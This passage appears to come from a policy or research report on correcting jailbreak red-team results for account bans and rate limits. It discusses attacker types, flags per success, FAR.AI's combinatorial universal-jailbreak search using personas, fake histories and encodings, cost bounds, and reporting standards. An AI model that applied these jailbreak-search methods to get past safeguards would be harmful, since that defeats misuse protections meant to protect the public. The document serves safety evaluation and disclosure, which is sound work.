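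The reduction nearly disappears if the novice gets a reliable jailbreak from someone else and needs only one answer, because the novice no longer has to risk bans while searching for a jailbreak. For a longer project, the reduction depends on how often using the jailbreak triggers a flag. At the 10% flag rate in the earlier example, the novice would need four or five accounts, which would be a serious problem for some novices and a minor expense for others.

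Organised criminals can get accounts, stolen keys or reseller access before they begin. Bans still delay them somewhat, particularly if the provider can connect their accounts and close them together. Whether the delay matters depends on the crime. In one intrusion linked to ShinyHunters, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban that takes two days to review would come too late to affect that intrusion, although it might prevent the next one. A group that needs an AI model every day for months gives the provider more chances to interrupt it, and each interruption may delay it by days. It is reasonable to assume that such a group can replace its access within minutes after a single ban and within days after a takedown, and that takedowns are rare.

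States and large companies have the money and staff to keep replacing banned accounts. They may also have another model ready to use. One researcher linked to Chinese military institutions used Claude to build software for targeting air defences, and connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Banning that researcher may slow the work by removing the better assistant, but the project would still have AI. For an attacker like this, bans justify only a small reduction from the success rate of a red team exempt from bans, and almost none if the attack can finish before anyone reviews the account.

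## What must a report state for readers to correct its result?

The reductions suggested above for different attackers are judgements, partly because red-team reports rarely include the numbers needed to calculate them. A report usually gives one or two measures of how well an attack worked, and those measures determine which corrections readers can make.

In a hypothetical campaign, a red team exempt from bans and rate limits makes 3,000 attempts over 40 hours and spends $300 on queries. Fifteen attempts succeed, and the safeguards flag 600. The developer could accurately report this result as an attack success rate of 0.5%, 40 hours of expert work, a cost of $300, or 40 flags per success. It could also report the success rate at several attacker budgets.

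| Number published | Correction it allows | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Estimate the chance of success for any number of attempts, if all are equally likely to work | Attempts an ordinary account would allow, and how much requests differ |
| Success by attacker budget | Use the result for the number of attempts an ordinary account would allow | What that number is |
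| Expert hours | Add the time lost to bans and rate limits | Number of bans, attempts per hour, and any inside help |
| Money spent | Add the price of replacement accounts | Number of accounts lost |
| Flags per success | Work out how many accounts an attacker would lose under any ban rule | Time and money needed to replace an account |

Readers can work out how many accounts an attacker would lose only if the report states how many attempts were flagged. At 40 flags per success, an attacker whose accounts are each banned after five flags would need eight or nine accounts, as in the earlier flag-and-ban example. If the safeguards had flagged 15 attempts instead of 600, the team's success rate, hours and spending could have been the same, but an attacker would have had a 97% chance of success on a single account. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published flags per success for any of the jailbreak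 tests described earlier.

### Success by attacker budget

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra using automated attackers with a budget of *n* attempts. The attackers conversed with the model over several turns and adapted to its answers. OpenAI plotted the model's pass rate for a range of budgets. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of the model's training.

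A curve like this is useful because bans mainly limit the number of attempts. If a provider would close an account after about 20 attempts, the reader can use the result for 20, or for 100 if the attacker has five accounts that the provider can't link.

The shape of the curve can also indicate whether success rates vary between requests. If attacks were independent, a model that withstood 97% of single attacks would withstand ten in a row 74% of the time and a hundred in a row 5% of the time. A slower decline suggests that the rates do vary, which Feng and colleagues' formula allows for.

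But the Astra test doesn't show how many attacks an ordinary account would allow. OpenAI ran it without the production safeguards, so there were no classifier flags to count. Each attack also took several messages, any of which might be flagged on the live service, so a single ten-message attack could get an account banned. OpenAI could find out by replaying the same attacks against the full system and counting the flags.

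### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often measures safeguards by how long its red team takes to break them. The UK government announced in December 2025 that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that this applies to the models with the strongest safeguards, and only to certain categories of malicious request.

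Jailbreak times also vary between companies. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different providers. Requests that companies have put less effort into blocking can take about ten minutes. More recently, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

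If a report states how many hours an attack took, a reader can add the time an attacker would lose to bans. But the reader needs to know how many bans there would have been. The same newspaper article describes another attack, on an unnamed system, in which the team sent thousands of automated questions. If a six-hour search included 3,000 questions, a customer limited to 100 an hour would need 30 hours to send them, before losing any time to bans.

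Bans can also change the comparison between two models. Suppose a tester exempt from bans took ten minutes to find a jailbreak on an older model and 400 minutes on a newer one, a 40-fold increase. If an ordinary user would lose an account after each hour of searching and need six hours to replace it, that user would finish on the older model before the first ban. On the newer model, the user would lose six accounts and take about 43 hours in total, roughly 250 times as long. If the user could replace accounts instantly, the increase would still be 40-fold.

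These are also specialists' hours, and a novice might take far longer or never succeed.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures safeguards in dollars. In July 2026 it compared four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test used 360 attacker goals, which are harmful requests that a jailbreak is meant to get answered. Language models generated the goals, and the researchers selected and checked them. Each of five threat domains had 72 goals: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the goals asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half made the harmful purpose obvious.

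The researchers divided known jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks, such as personas, fake conversation histories and ways of encoding text. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

FAR.AI tested the combinations in three stages because trying every one on every request was impractical. It first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain and advanced it in any domain where it worked on at least four. The second stage used 24 new requests, and a combination had to work on at least half of them to advance. The last stage used all 72 requests, and FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

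| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says its headline prices are for a low-effort attacker and that it expects someone with real expertise to find many more attacks that work.

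The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical paper doesn't support this for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that pass the 75% test in at least one domain. None passed it in biology on Grok 4.5.

### Three prices for the same safeguards

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing the total it spent on the random search against Grok, about $3,700, by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, and the first may cost more than $58 to find, because the 63 may include many small variations of the same trick.

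The *AI Security Leaderboard* paper therefore includes a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. In simplified form:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to reliably tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85%. The full formula also gives a higher cost when the successful combinations are similar, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks.

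| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain.

FAR.AI's third estimate is for an attacker who skips the quick test and tries every combination on all 103 requests, which raises the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok to $954. The estimate for the same safeguards is therefore $24 as an average, $206 for a careful attacker or $954 for a careless one. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the average but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains by the careful attacker's estimate, perhaps because many of the successful cyber attacks were similar. The order of the models stays the same in all of FAR.AI's checks, so the prices are more reliable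 for comparing models than for forecasting what an attacker would pay.

### Why the bound is $14,200

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those results are right-censored. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did.

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about three in 1,000 such combinations would. FAR.AI's formula therefore counts three successes instead of zero. At that rate, an attacker picking from the same pool would need to try about 333 combinations on average, and FAR.AI multiplies this number by the cost of testing each one to get its bound. With the same safeguards, the bound would have been about $28,400 if FAR.AI had tested 2,000 combinations without success, and about $1,420 if it had tested only 100.

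Grok and Gemini have the same bound in biology as Fable 5 has in every domain, because the same test found nothing in each case. This doesn't mean that their biology safeguards are as strong as Fable's.

The bound also describes an average search. If exactly three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who spent about $4,300 to try 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. The paper's statement that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k" is therefore too strong.

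Other kinds of attack could be much cheaper. FAR.AI left out methods that learn from the target's responses, including the automated attack that UK AISI ran against earlier safeguards for roughly $330. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026 someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard's finding of no universal jailbreaks was accurate for the combinations FAR.AI tried, but it could not rule out this one.

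The automated grader may have missed some jailbreaks too. FAR.AI compared the grader's verdicts with human labels for 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful ones and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail the test.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. They can't have been spread completely evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. But grading errors may help explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks in biology. Another explanation is that both companies' interfaces block most plain biology requests before the model can answer.

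### Bans are missing from the price

The *AI Security Leaderboard* cost formula covers the price of queries, the number of combinations and the number of attempts per combination. It has no term for banned accounts, replacement accounts or the attacker's time. FAR.AI used the companies' APIs and does not state whether its accounts were exempt from bans. The first stage alone required 60,000 attempts per model, which would have made an ordinary account very conspicuous.

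The costs missing from the formula could be trivial or larger than all the costs in it. Suppose that finding a chemical jailbreak for Grok takes 250 attempts, that 20% of them are flagged, and that SpaceXAI closes an account at its fifth flag. The attacker would need about ten accounts. Phone verification for all of them, at the average US price, would add less than $3 to the $102 estimate. A non-refundable $50 deposit on each account would add $500, raising the cost of the jailbreak to almost six times the estimate.

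FAR.AI recorded something related to flags, which was how often the interface blocked a request before the model produced anything. It sent each request to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5's interface blocked every request. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked 94% of the openly harmful cyber requests but none of the openly harmful chemical ones, which the model itself almost always refused.

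Reports should give flags per success separately for each domain. Not every flag comes with a block, but if the two tend to occur together, someone seeking cyber help from GPT-5.6 Sol could lose accounts much faster than someone seeking chemical help. FAR.AI could add these figures to the leaderboard by counting blocks during its jailbreak search as well, though only the companies can count flags that testers never see.

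### What the standards ask for

UK AISI's guidance is a natural place to look for reporting rules. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as steps for developers to follow, with a template of questions to answer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards that the developer plans to use.
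3. Collect and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

In the first step, which matters most for correcting a result, the AI Security Institute suggests that developers name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. For example, a developer could state that it expects a novice to have two accounts and a criminal group to have fifty. In the third step, the evidence may come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or one at a time. Readers need to know which, because a test of system safeguards alone leaves out the access safeguards that make accounts hard to replace.

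The US guidance is more specific about red teams. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a voluntary guide for developers of AI models that could be used for serious harm. The second draft, from January 2025, appears to be the latest. It recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with an attacker's. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate with more resources, additional access or a task divided into smaller parts. This resembles the penetration testers' argument for allowlisting and has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much extra access makes up for having a month less than the attacker.

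NIST also asks developers to record the team's goal, its members' expertise, and the "resources, level of access, and time available". These cover much of what a reader needs. But NIST suggests waiving the terms of service for testers and doesn't ask developers to record the waiver. A developer could accurately describe the access as "API access to the public model" whether or not the account was exempt.

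NIST advises developers to account for any gap between the evaluators' effort and an attacker's when they interpret capability test results, but it gives no method for doing so. It also warns that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice is also voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes commitments to build safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. A developer's evidence can include tests from accounts exempt from bans and rate limits, but the AI Office would need to know about the exemption to judge how the live service would perform against an ordinary user.

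GovAI recommends standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how well models perform afterwards. It also wants developers to publish how often safeguards block harmless requests. That rate would help readers judge how low a provider could set the number of flags that triggers a ban.

A report can warn readers in one sentence not to treat its results as a success rate for attackers on the live service. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does this in its abstract, which says that the institute tested the models "with cyber safeguards disabled" and that the results therefore do not reflect public use.

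### Severity ratings

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss jailbreak risks. It runs from 0, for purely informational findings, to 4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

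Four scores determine the rating:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

None of these shows how many flags the jailbreak draws or whether the tester could have been banned. The finished jailbreak in the earlier flag-and-ban example drew flags on 1% of its 200 attempts, so one account would probably be enough. At 50%, the attacker would need about twenty accounts, but the jailbreak could still get the same rating.

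The discovery score comes closest to accounting for bans, because a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero. But a jailbreak that takes an expert who is exempt from bans two weeks to find might take an ordinary user months. Whoever assigns the score needs to know whether it reflects the expert's effort or the ordinary user's.

Anthropic allows assessors to raise the calculated rating but not to lower it. By contrast, penetration testers can lower a CVSS score if the client has a firewall that makes the flaw harder to exploit. Anthropic's cautious rule prevents a developer from dismissing a serious jailbreak by pointing to a ban system that nobody has tested. But the rating also can't show the benefit of a ban system that works well. A developer could keep the rating unchanged and publish the jailbreak's flag rate next to it.

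Others want more outside control over the ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but object that developers often grade jailbreaks using unpublished criteria. They add that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks. They want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for experts to check its ratings, and propose an independent organisation that would eventually grade jailbreaks and publish how long each company takes to fix them. Repair times would also help readers estimate how long a jailbreak remains useful, which is an input to the time-cost method. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended in June that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity itself.

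### What to disclose

The table lists six items that would let readers correct a result for bans. The last column shows whether each comes from an existing source or from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Item | What the report should state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Account status | Whether the provider could ban or restrict the testers, and whether flags made the safeguards stricter | Calculations; NIST asks only for the level of access |
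| Limits | Rate limits, number of attempts, hours worked and the reason testing stopped | Sources: NIST for time and resources, the PCI Security Standards Council for restrictions on testing; calculations for attempts |
| Inside information | What testers knew or received that an ordinary user would not, and when they received it | Sources: NIST for access, the ECB for the timing of help |
| Would-be bans | When an ordinary account would have been banned, and under what rule | Source: Clymer and colleagues |
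| Flags per success | Separate figures for finding a jailbreak and for using it, in each domain | Calculations, building on the flag counts of Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Replacement cost | The time and money that the developer assumes an attacker needs for each new account | Source: Clymer and colleagues for time; calculations for money |
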